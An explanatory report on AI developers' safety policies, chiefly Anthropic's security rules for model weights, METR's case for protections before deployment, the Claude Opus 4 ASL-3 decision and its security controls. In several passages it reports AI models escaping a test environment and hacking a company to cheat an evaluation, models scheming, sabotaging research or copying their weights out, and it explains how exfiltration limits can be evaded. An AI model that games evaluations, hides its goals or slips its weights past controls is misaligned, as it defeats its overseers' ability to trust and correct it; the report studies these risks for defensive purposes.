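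The last fallback was a pause in pre-training. If a model required the ASL-3 security standard and the standard was not yet in place, Anthropic would not train another model with "comparable or greater" capabilities. Comparable meant at least 1x the earlier model's effective compute. Staff would track the new model's capabilities during pre-training and stop training if they matched the earlier model's. Training could resume once the security standard was met, even if the safeguards on use were unfinished.

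### The first model to need protection

The invented figures from the worked timeline can illustrate the effect of the pause. Suppose training takes five months, testing one and the security work twelve, and Anthropic starts the security work only when testing leaves it unsure whether the model has crossed the threshold. On the same day, it starts training a successor with four times the effective compute, and that compute grows at a steady pace.

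| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | The first model trains under ASL-2 security |
| 6 | The test leaves doubt; the first model's weights move to an isolated network; security work and the successor's training begin |
| 7.25 | The successor draws level with the first model, and its training pauses |
| 18 | ASL-3 security is ready, and training resumes |
| 21.75 | The successor is finished, instead of at month 11 |

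For the successor, the rule works like the 2023 promise to have security in place before training. The pause lasts almost eleven months, so Anthropic has a strong reason to start the security work early. The comparison is also simple, because nobody has to test the successor for weapons knowledge in the middle of a run. The paused checkpoint is about as capable as the model that Anthropic has just moved into the isolated network, so it needs to go there too.

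The rule doesn't protect the first model, because it compares a new run with a model that Anthropic has already judged to need protection, and there isn't one before month 6. The first model's checkpoints spend six months under ASL-2 security, including a month as finished weights, even if the isolated network is ready on the day of the test result. If Anthropic ran its full assessment partway through the first model's training, the rule would presumably stop the rest of that run, but the existing weights would still have been under-protected until then.

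Anthropic restated its general promise not to train models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate security. That promise covers the first such model, but Anthropic had no procedure for recognising that model beforehand. The nearest thing was a footnote that gave the RSO discretion. If a model tested "just barely below" a threshold, the RSO could hold further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until ASL-3 measures were in place. The RSO could also order a full assessment when neither trigger had been met. Used well, the cap could stop the run that would have produced the first dangerous model. But both powers were optional, and the cap could apply only if an earlier model had come close enough to the threshold to cause concern.

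The 1x comparison can also miss gains from post-training, because Anthropic defined effective compute by the performance of a pre-trained model before post-training. If a new run stops at half the earlier model's effective compute and then gets a post-training technique that gives a fivefold gain, the size that Davidson and colleagues found for most of the techniques they studied, the new model ends up at 2.5 times the earlier model's level on the relevant tasks without triggering a pause. Anthropic would have to catch it through the six-month rule or the RSO's judgement.

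Anthropic could also relax all of these rules. Version 1.0 had allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. Under version 2.0, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic argued that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. For weight security, this argument holds only if the rival's model is about as capable and as easy to steal. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and to press the US government for regulation.

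### The thresholds for AI research

Version 2.0 had a single threshold for AI research, which covered both automating a junior researcher's work and dramatically accelerating effective scaling. The threshold required at least ASL-3 security, and Anthropic expected to also need protection against states, especially for dramatic acceleration. Version 2.1, in force from 31 March 2025, split the threshold in two.

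| Threshold | Ability | Security required |
|---|---|---|
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 |
| AI R&D-5 | Cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling | At least ASL-4, meant to stop theft by states |

For both thresholds, Anthropic also required or expected a written case that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing their own goals to an acceptable level. The split made the security requirement for dramatic acceleration firmer, but it dropped the earlier expectation of something stronger than ASL-3 for the automated junior researcher. In a May 2025 changelog entry, Anthropic gave the reason that the dangers it had in mind at AI R&D-4 generally did not depend on theft and came from AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company. Sabotage may be the most likely danger, but a rival that stole such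 a model could run many copies of it as its own researchers, and ASL-3 security does not aim to stop a state that targets Anthropic specifically.

Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration numerically. It estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the computation used for training had grown 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms had added a factor of 2.8, and post-training had added a factor of about 3, which was an informal guess. Together these factors give about 35-fold progress a year. A model would cross AI R&D-5 if two years of such progress happened in one, or if Anthropic projected that it would. That is a gain of 35 squared, or roughly a thousandfold, in one year.

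The critic in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* raised several objections to this number. Effective compute has to be inferred from noisy benchmarks. By the time anyone observes a thousandfold increase over the past year, progress is already faster than that. And if raw computation keeps growing at the same rate, progress from other sources has to be about 2.7 times as fast to double the overall rate. Anthropic's definition counts projections as well as observations, which partly answers these objections. An observed increase would still be a very late signal for weight security, because the weights of the model responsible for the acceleration would have existed for much of that year.

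Anthropic did set an earlier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. Failing these tasks was enough to show that a model had not reached either research threshold. By the time a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 security standard. It would then report on its progress and begin testing for the full thresholds.

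This is the only place in versions 2.0 and 2.1 where Anthropic tied security to a capability that comes before the dangerous one. It was also softer than the 2023 rule, under which success on tasks of this length was enough to put a model at ASL-3, as a sign that it might be able to copy itself and keep running. By October 2024 Anthropic had concluded that abilities at that level did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. The critic in the discussion under *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* found the change unexplained and thought it much riskier to draw the line at the ability to automate AI research.

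AI R&D-5 shared its only checkpoint with AI R&D-4, although the security it required was harder to build. In version 2.1, Anthropic described ASL-4 security only by the attacker it should stop and listed no controls. Anthropic promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training a model that reached that threshold. It could write such a description in weeks, but in 2023 it had thought that this kind of protection would take years of advance planning.

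The same update dropped the 2023 promise to define the next level's tests before building models at the current one. Anthropic reasoned that capability thresholds do not fall neatly into levels, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This is a sensible way to keep the list current, but it means the company will plan the next level of security while it is already installing the current one.

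## January 2025: the argument that testing before release comes too late

By the end of 2024, Anthropic's policy covered stored weights as well as released models, but many developers' safety policies still focused on testing models shortly before release. On 17 January 2025, METR criticised this emphasis in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Its examples included OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies and METR's own past evaluations.

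METR argued that a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Testing before sale suits products that mainly endanger their buyers. A car that fails its crash test, for example, hurts nobody as long as it stays in the factory. METR accepted that the same approach would suit AI if most of the danger came from malicious customers or mass use.

### How an unreleased model can cause harm

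Someone may steal a model's weights, or the methods needed to train a similar model. METR pointed out that training is harder to undo than use. A company can withdraw a model from customers or tell its staff to stop using it, which ends the risks of that use, but if it stops training, someone can still steal the existing checkpoints.

Employees may also misuse an unreleased model, and METR doubted that society wants a few people to decide in secret how to use a very powerful one. A model with goals its makers did not intend might act on its own, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers. Some of this could happen during training, before anyone has tested the model.

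Testing earlier helps against misuse by staff and against a model acting on its own, because the company can restrict or monitor the model before using it. It helps much less against theft, because the security takes just as long to build. In the worked timeline, getting the test result a month sooner cuts the exposure of the finished weights only from thirteen months to twelve.

Events in 2026 supported METR's worry about models acting on their own. That July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. According to *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026), OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test, and Anthropic's models hacked three companies during its own testing. These incidents show that unreleased models can do damage, but they are poor evidence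 of how often outsiders steal weights. METR did not estimate how often that happens or what earlier security would cost.

METR compared powerful AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where society requires strong security long before anyone uses the product. The comparison is fair for theft, but a laboratory usually knows how dangerous a pathogen is before receiving it, whereas an AI developer has to decide on security when it can only guess what the model will be able to do.

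### Forecast, test earlier and secure the weights first

METR wanted developers to improve that guess by forecasting the capabilities of planned models, for instance by extrapolating from existing ones. It wanted them to use the forecasts to decide which models to train, and to avoid any that their safeguards could not handle. Anthropic had promised forecasts in 2023, but only to inform its executives and board.

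METR also wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, and always before widespread internal use. It asked them to prioritize securing model weights "before developing even more powerful models". This security request is milder than Anthropic's 2023 promise, because METR did not specify which attackers the security had to stop.

METR thought release tests could prevent many harms, such as customers using a model for cybercrime, and were probably necessary, but that the other measures were much more neglected. It also wanted companies to disclose how they decide to build larger models, including models they keep private. It objected that secrecy exposes the public to risks without its knowledge or consent. It conceded that secrecy gives some protection, presumably because thieves are less likely to go after a model they have not heard of.

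### Models that do AI research before anyone can buy them

The time between finishing a model and releasing it matters most if the model can do AI research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a primer from the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour that an AI company could automate. A company that could expand from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions might gain more by keeping the model to itself than by selling access, which would also give its competitors the same tool. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use some of their most advanced systems only internally, possibly for as long as those systems are in service. A rule that requires security at release would not apply to a model that is never released.

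Stix and colleagues admitted that they had little public evidence. Their clearest example was GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for six months before release. In a later case, Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Internal use has also become much more valuable. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, put the share of Anthropic's internal AI research led by Claude at 26%, up from under 1% in February.

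Stealing an internal model can also save a thief work. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that AI companies often use "helpful-only" versions for research. These comply with any request, so, as with a base model, a thief has no refusals to remove. Companies can also keep changing an internal model without settling on a version to release, so a single test soon goes out of date. Kwon and Casper found gaps in how recent laws cover internal models.

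Stix and colleagues placed weight theft outside the scope of their primer, but their account of internal use is relevant to it. If a company relies on a model for its research, many employees and automated systems need access to it, and each is a possible route to the weights. The company will also be reluctant to move the model to an isolated network, the interim measure that Anthropic's 2024 policy suggested.

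In autumn 2026, METR got an unusually close look at models of this kind. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published this finding on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. Advocates of early security can cite that delay, though the low risk gives others a reason to favour waiting. Outsiders have to take much of the underlying judgement on trust. For a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it might have helped competitors.

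### The case for waiting

The main argument for waiting is proportionality, the principle that safeguards should match demonstrated danger. Every model Anthropic had tested by the end of 2024 fell below its ASL-3 thresholds. Stronger security for those models would have required money and skilled engineers, who could have spent the time fixing known weaknesses elsewhere.

Strong security also slows research, including safety research. People who study how a model works, or try to make it misbehave, often need the weights themselves. If a careful company slows down and a careless one does not, the careless company may end up with the most capable model.

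Forecasts are uncertain, so a rule based on them will often require protection for models that prove harmless. After several of these false alarms, staff will take the next alarm less seriously. If the company abandons the rule, it will no longer protect a later model that does prove dangerous.

Even people who want stricter rules take these costs into account. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers test each new model for a fixed period, initially ten days and perhaps rising to ninety, before using it internally for anything else. The proposal exempts models below a minimum capability level, to avoid covering many benign ones. It does not block further training, because that would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and better training methods would accumulate during the delay. This may be a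 good compromise for the risks of internal use, but it does nothing about theft, because the weights are on the company's servers throughout the test period.

Finally, theft matters less if the thief could download a similar model for free. Three days after METR published its argument, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a reasoning model that scored close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests. But a leading developer's newest unreleased model is usually better than any model the thief could download.

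The most important reply to these objections is that a company can recover from building security too early but cannot get stolen weights back. Whether this justifies building it early depends on how likely the harm is and how much the precaution costs, because people often accept small chances of irreversible harm.

### An expected-cost comparison

Four quantities are enough for a rough comparison:

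- p is the chance that the finished model is over the capability threshold.
- q is the chance of a theft that early security would have prevented, during the period before late security is ready.
- H is the expected harm if someone steals a model that is over the threshold.
- C is the cost of the security, including lost research time.

A developer that waits faces an expected theft loss of p × q × H. It must also buy the security if the test shows that the model is over the threshold, which adds p × C. A developer that builds early pays C whatever happens. Building early is therefore cheaper when

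p × q × H > (1 − p) × C.

The right-hand side is the expected waste, the money spent on protecting a model that proves harmless.

These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose p is 20%, q is 5% and C is $100 million. Suppose also that a theft has a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe that costs $200 billion, which makes H $20 billion. Waiting then has an expected cost of $220 million, with $200 million from theft and $20 million from late security. Building early costs $100 million. If p is 5%, waiting has an expected cost of $55 million and is the better choice. The two options cost the same when p is about 9%.

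The other inputs move this break-even point a long way.

| Change to the illustrative case | Early security is cheaper once p exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Theft is less likely (q = 1%) | 33% |
| Early security stops only half of the thefts it was meant to stop | 17% |
| A similar open-weight model is available (H = $2 billion) | 50% |
| The security also delays the release (C = $500 million) | 33% |
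| The security serves three models, so this one bears a third of the cost | 3% |
| The company counts only its own losses (H = $1 billion) | 67% |

H is probably the hardest of these to estimate, and a large enough error in H alone could reverse the answer. But for a company deciding how to protect its next model, p usually determines the answer. The chance of theft and the cost of security change fairly slowly, whereas p can go from negligible to substantial within a model generation or two. A capability test is supposed to reveal p, but the test comes after the company has made its decision.

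Much of the disagreement between METR and the defenders of waiting is about forecasting. If a developer can tell a year ahead whether a model has a 2% or a 20% chance of crossing the threshold, it can wait at 2% and start strengthening security at 20%, which makes the proportionality objection much weaker. If it can't, it has to choose between many false alarms and a dangerous model under weak security. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which is mainly about loss of control, Cotra (2026) thought it hard to put a confident bound on risk even a few months ahead. That is a reason for developers near a threshold to assume a substantial chance of crossing it, but a weaker reason for developers whose models are far below one.

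At the 9% break-even point, ten out of eleven models that get early protection will turn out not to have needed it. Even a well-chosen rule will produce so many false alarms that it looks wasteful most of the time, and a company that doesn't accept this in advance will drop the rule.

The last row of the table is the best argument against leaving the choice to developers. METR described the risks of possessing a powerful model as externalities, meaning that they fall on people outside the company. In the example, the public would want early security once the chance of crossing the threshold reached 9%, but a company that considered only its own losses would wait until the chance reached 67%.

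If a model can automate AI research, months of wide internal use increase q. H is also harder to limit, because a thief could use the model to build a better one, and there may be no open-weight model close enough in capability to reduce H. But C is higher too, because restricting access slows the research that makes the model valuable.

### Calls to test during training

By July 2026, some evaluators thought release testing no longer worked well even for its original purpose. Testers told Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they sometimes had days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Hobbhahn went further, arguing that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable model with bad goals would do damage during training or internal tests.

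That month, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposed an alternative in which outside evaluators examine checkpoints, training data and the developer's decisions while the developer is still refining a model. Apollo is concerned about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A model might show signs of scheming halfway through training but learn to hide them by the end. Apollo was very uncertain whether scheming would be easier to detect during training, but thought it likely enough to justify the assessments.

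The proposal also partly addresses the cost objection. A release test needs a finished or nearly finished model, so testing can delay the launch, whereas outsiders can study checkpoints while training continues. For theft, though, the larger cost is the security itself, and early tests reduce it only by giving the company more time to build that security. Outside testing can also give thieves new ways to reach the model. Apollo suggested running the analysis on the developer's own machines and limiting how much data could leave them.

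UK AISI, the British government's testing body, had earlier suggested running such tests when a model in training beats the previous best on general benchmarks. This simple trigger would give a rough early estimate of p with little effort, but only after the first valuable checkpoints exist.

In the autumn, attention turned to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking all leading developers to let independent evaluators assess their training, oversight and safeguards as well as their models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cited METR's 2025 argument and maintained that tests on a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose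 much earlier in development.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. One of the assessors, Apollo, is sending six people for four months. They will study whether models try to subvert their developers' controls during training, testing and internal use (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). All four of the pilot's questions concern subversion by models, not theft of the weights by outsiders.

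## May 2025: Anthropic activates ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 without a finding

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. It kept Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 protections and made Opus 4 its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic's tests had not established whether Opus 4 crossed a capability threshold, and a rule it had written seven months earlier required the stronger protections for any model that it could not show was below the threshold.

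### The choice made after Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic's previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it was far enough below CBRN-3, the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to stay under ASL-2. But it had improved on some proxy tasks for biological weapons work, and Anthropic expected its next models to soon be near or past the threshold. After the launch, Anthropic decided to put enhanced protections on its next top model even if tests had not yet shown that the model needed them.

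Anthropic said it activated ASL-3 without a finding because it wanted to be ready to apply the protections before they might be required, and because it expected to have to correct and refine them and wanted to start early. At the launch of Opus 4 it admitted that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect". The second reason is a good one, because some faults appear only in daily use, and it is better to find them before a model is known to be dangerous.

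About twelve weeks separated the two launches. That is very little time to build this kind of security, but Anthropic had been working on the ASL-3 measures since 2023, so the choice after February was mostly about when to finish and activate them. Accounts of the timing differ slightly. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic placed the decision "in the lead up to releasing" Opus 4, while *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reported that the company made it during the model's development. The accounts are compatible if Anthropic made a general choice after February and confirmed it later, but none of them gives a date.

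### What the tests showed

Anthropic tested several versions of each model from different points in training, including helpful-only versions. Its *System Card* (2025) for both models explains that the versions differed in their strengths, so staff gave the decision-makers every version's scores. One internal team wrote the capability report, another criticised it, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided.

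Most of the tests were what Anthropic calls rule-out evaluations. If a model scores below the bar, Anthropic can be confident that it lacks the dangerous ability. A higher score shows only that this test cannot rule the ability out. A rule-in evaluation, meant to show that a model has the ability, needs a higher bar and usually a trial with human participants, which is slower and harder to run. Because Anthropic concentrated on ruling out, it was more likely to end up uncertain than to find that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

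The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial, which measures how much a model improves people's performance. Groups of eight to ten participants, recruited through two contracting firms, had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. That July, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

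Participants in the control group averaged 25%, those with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and those with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times the control score would keep risk acceptable and that five times would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times, within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

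That caution was justified, because the trial was small and its scores varied widely. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, Opus 4 would have been at the limit, and Anthropic gave a range of 13 percentage points either side of the control average. No model could have reached the upper bar of five times the control score, because with the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have scored only four times as much. The trial's results could therefore leave doubt about whether a model was over the threshold, but could not show by that measure that it was.

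Two virology tasks tested whether a model could complete a long, multi-step process of acquiring a virus, covering design and laboratory planning. Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out ASL-3, a score above 80% as ruling it in, and a score in between as requiring further evaluation. The table shows these results alongside two others.

| Test | Anthropic's bar | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
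|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Acceptable up to 2.8× | 1.53× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Virology task 1 | Out below 50%, in above 80% | Slightly below Sonnet 4 | 55% | 83% |
| Virology task 2 | Out below 50%, in above 80% | Slightly below Sonnet 4 | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons knowledge questions better than experts | 27 of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |

On the first virology task, Opus 4 scored above the level Anthropic had set for ruling ASL-3 in. Anthropic wrote that the results on the two tasks increased its concern, but it did not treat one high score as a finding. There was also evidence against a finding. Opus 4 did no better than older models on the knowledge questions, although Anthropic thought the grading of those questions was unreliable. Every participant in the uplift trial made at least one critical error.

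Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, also gave mixed results. Over three days, Deloitte's biosecurity staff found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process of acquiring a weapon but still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some of Anthropic's outside testers reported that the model performed qualitatively differently from any they had tested.

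Anthropic put Sonnet 4 through much the same tests as Opus 4 and cleared it. In the uplift trial, Sonnet 4 was barely ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Deloitte's experts found those two models similar. But Sonnet 4 scored above the rule-out bar on both virology tasks, which should have left the question open. Anthropic pointed out that it was below the rule-in bar and relied on the rest of the evidence. The uplift trial also used an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4. Anthropic planned more analysis but did not expect it to change the decision. The overall difference between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 seems real, but executives used their judgement to treat them differently, and no single score would have separated them in the same way.

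### What Anthropic claimed about Opus 4

Anthropic said it had not determined that Opus 4 had passed the CBRN-3 threshold, but could not rule out that further testing would show this. It had ruled out the need for ASL-4. It called the activation of ASL-3 "precautionary" and "provisional", and said it might remove or adjust the protections and return to ASL-2 if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold. It said it had not settled the matter before the launch because working out which side of a threshold a model is on takes longer as models get close to it.

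The procedure included ruling out ASL-4, because doubt about one level could otherwise hide a problem at the next. For weapons, Anthropic asked whether the model could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. All the models it tested scored below the rule-out threshold on four of six computational biology tasks, and an outside expert who spent two days with Opus 4 found it about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic called its assessment of this risk preliminary, but the model appeared to be well below the capability threshold.

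The evidence on AI research was thinner. None of four researchers who tried Opus 4 on their own work thought it could replace a junior colleague, as a model at the AI R&D-4 threshold could. It scored 0.355 on a set of internal research tasks, below the cutoff of 0.6 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.440. Opus 4 was generally the stronger model, so its lower score may mean that it was not tested properly. Anthropic suspected that its prompts suited the older model better. A mistake would have mattered less than usual for weight security, because AI R&D-4 required the ASL-3 security that Anthropic was activating anyway.

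Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published at the time of the release, went further than Anthropic had by describing Opus 4 as a model the company had classified as risky. It argued that Anthropic may have abandoned its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 first, which the company had by then deleted from the policy. Obsolete later added that a marked-up copy of the policy discussed the deletion, but the company's version history did not explicitly highlight it. Anthropic therefore complied with the policy then in force, but readers relying on the 2023 text would have expected it to define ASL-4 first.

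### How precautionary the precaution was

Anthropic described preparing the protections and activating them in the same way, but only the preparation was voluntary. No test had yet required the protections when Anthropic prepared them after February. By the launch on 22 May, its own tests had left doubts it could not resolve, and version 2.2 of the RSP, in force from 14 May, still required the protections in that case. Anthropic's announcement nevertheless described the activation as a choice that the policy allowed.

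The voluntary preparation mattered more. Without it, Anthropic would have had a nearly finished model in May for which it could not yet rule out the need for ASL-3, and no ASL-3 security in place. It would have had to use the policy's fallbacks, which would probably have kept Opus 4 from customers. Because it had prepared early, Anthropic could activate ASL-3 while still in doubt and launch the model.

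Anthropic therefore activated the protections before any finding, and they were in place at release. How much protection Opus 4 had against theft during its development depends on whether they were also in place before its weights existed.

Many people used the model before 22 May. Anthropic asked employees to spend at least an hour each looking for problems in near-final versions, and staff also used Opus 4 in their ordinary work in the weeks before launch. Apollo Research tested an early version for deception and sabotage, and US and UK government testing bodies ran their own assessments. Capable versions, some of them without refusals, were therefore in regular use inside Anthropic while its staff were still deciding which level of protection the model needed. This doesn't show that outsiders could reach the weights, since a tester can use a model without holding a copy.

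The published evidence on security in those months is incomplete:

- **When training took place.** Anthropic's training data included public web pages as of March 2025, so at least part of the training happened after the February launch that prompted the decision. Anthropic has not said when it saved the first checkpoint.
- **What the policy required.** In the version of the RSP that took effect eight days before the launch, Anthropic wrote that all its models "must" meet the ASL-2 standards "at present". ASL-2 was therefore still the formal minimum when Opus 4 was close to finished. The same version also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard.
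- **What controls existed.** At launch, Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls, some of them preliminary, and said that outsiders had already audited the initial design. It gave no date on which any control began to work.
- **What Anthropic believed.** It thought its security was sufficient to stop a model of Opus 4's ability from copying itself out. That is a claim about the model escaping and says little about a skilled human thief.

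These facts fit two possibilities. Anthropic may have had most of the controls running by the time the finished weights existed, with only the formal activation left for launch day. Or it may have completed them in the last weeks, in which case the finished weights and several versions without refusals spent some time under ASL-2 security. Anthropic's remark that it wanted to develop, test and refine the protections before they were needed favours the first possibility, though the wording of the May policy slightly favours the second.

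More is public about the safeguards on use than about weight security. Before the launch, Anthropic ran a reward programme in which outsiders tried to break its new filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that did not need them. No comparable account exists of the weight security in operation before May. Anthropic could settle whether it was in place by publishing the date on which the training cluster and research systems came under the new standard, and old dates would be of little use to an attacker.

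### Whether the doubt was ever resolved

Three months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) describes it as under ASL-3 "as a precautionary measure", the same status as Opus 4. The RSP did not require another full assessment because the new model was not "notably more capable" than the old one. Anthropic voluntarily ran automated tests but did not conduct a new uplift trial or expert red-teaming, the two kinds of evidence most likely to show whether the model had crossed the threshold. On the virology tasks, Opus 4.1 did slightly better than Opus 4 on one and slightly worse on the other, which did not help determine whether either model had crossed the threshold.

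Anthropic then shifted its effort to testing for ASL-4. A later Claude system card lists a virology uplift trial and expert red-teaming sessions that Anthropic had designed for that level. This made sense for a company whose models were improving. If a successor would probably need ASL-3 anyway, finding that Opus 4 had been just below the threshold would have brought little benefit, because Anthropic would have had to keep the security for the newer models. Lowering the safeguards on use might have brought more, since the filters use computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests.

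Anthropic does not appear to have published a finding on whether Opus 4 crossed the capability threshold, or to have returned the model to ASL-2. Keeping the stronger protections is good for security, but outsiders never learned whether Opus 4 needed them, which would have helped them judge how well Anthropic had set its warning level.

By early 2026 the hardest threshold to rule out was in AI research, and Anthropic had trouble ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed it. The security required at that threshold, AI R&D-4, was already in place because of the May 2025 activation. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy under which it had made these decisions. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model was the first assessed under the new version, which puts less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on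 an overall assessment of risk. After that change, Anthropic no longer had much reason to find out whether Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3.

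## What the May 2025 security standard protected against and what it left out

When it launched Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described the controls that guarded the model's weights. The ASL-3 Security Standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic decided which attackers this covered, and eight days before the launch it excluded most of its best-placed insiders. The value of the early activation depends on both the controls and the attackers covered.

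### From an employee's laptop to the weights

Anthropic planned for six kinds of attack. A thief could infect or steal an employee's device, hide malicious code in software that Anthropic uses, break into an office or coerce an employee, or attack internet-facing servers. Once inside with an ordinary account, the thief would try to gain wider permissions and would then have to move the weights out. A theft usually needs several of these steps in a row, so the defender has several chances to stop it.

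Anthropic reported more than 100 new controls on top of its ASL-2 security and explained four of them at some length.

| Control | What it makes harder | What could still work |
|---|---|---|
| Allow-list for software on staff devices | Running malware on a laptop | Abusing an approved program |
| Reviewed and signed code changes | Tampering with the systems that guard the weights | A change that looks harmless to reviewers |
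| Two-person approval for weight access | Theft through one hijacked account | A plausible request from a dishonest employee |
| Limits on outbound data | Copying the weights over the network | A slow copy that nobody notices, or a drive carried out of the building |

An allow-list lets a device run only programs that the company has approved, so an attacker can't simply trick someone into opening a new malicious file that traditional antivirus software may not recognise. Anthropic combined the list with software that watches devices for suspicious activity, and claimed only that the two together block "less sophisticated malware".

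A more skilled attacker may try to alter software that Anthropic already trusts. Anthropic therefore required extra reviews for some changes to sensitive code, a cryptographic signature on every change to that code, and a named team in charge of its most critical parts. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Anthropic thought these checks did not slow its engineers much.

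An employee who needs access to the weights themselves must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's permission at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. An attacker with a stolen password would still need the key and the second person's permission, and fewer accounts have standing access that an attacker could take over.

### Why the size of the weights helps the defender

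Anthropic regarded three of these controls as good practice at security-conscious companies. The fourth, limiting outbound data, was more experimental and relies on the very large size of a model's weights. The time needed to copy them is their size in bits divided by the connection speed. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying it at 1 billion bits a second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

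| Total outbound limit | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |

Anthropic has published neither the size of Opus 4 nor its bandwidth limits, so these figures are illustrative. If the model took up about 1 terabyte and outbound traffic were limited to 10 megabits a second, a thief who went unnoticed for a day would get about 108 gigabytes, roughly a tenth of the model, which is nearly useless without the rest. The security team would have days to notice the theft and cut the connection, compared with a couple of hours at 1 gigabit a second, but the limit does little if nobody is monitoring the traffic.

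Limits like these are practical because legitimate traffic can be small. A 1,000-token answer is about 4 kilobytes, so a 10-megabit connection could carry about 300 of them a second. But a popular service needs much more capacity. If its servers send out 1 gigabit a second in total, a thief who hides in 1% of the traffic can copy a terabyte in the same 9.3 days. A training cluster has much less reason to send data out, so its limit can be far tighter, which helps protect a model before release, when it has no customers.

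The limit also has to apply to the combined rate of all machines. If each of 100 machines may send 10 megabits a second, a thief who controls all of them can again copy the weights in 2.2 hours. A thief can also shrink the file by rounding the weights, for example from 16 bits each to 4, which cuts the copying time to a quarter but loses some quality. The limit gives almost no protection to small secrets, since 10 megabytes of training code can be copied in eight seconds at 10 megabits a second.

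Anthropic called its limits on outbound data preliminary. It expected them to become low enough over time that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise badly compromised its systems, so they were evidently not that low in May 2025. The work had already helped Anthropic learn what data was leaving its systems, which it had to know before it could restrict the flow. Anthropic also saw the limits as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, which it thought might eventually be necessary. Its October 2024 list of planned ASL-3 controls did not include outbound limits, so they seem to have been a fairly late addition.

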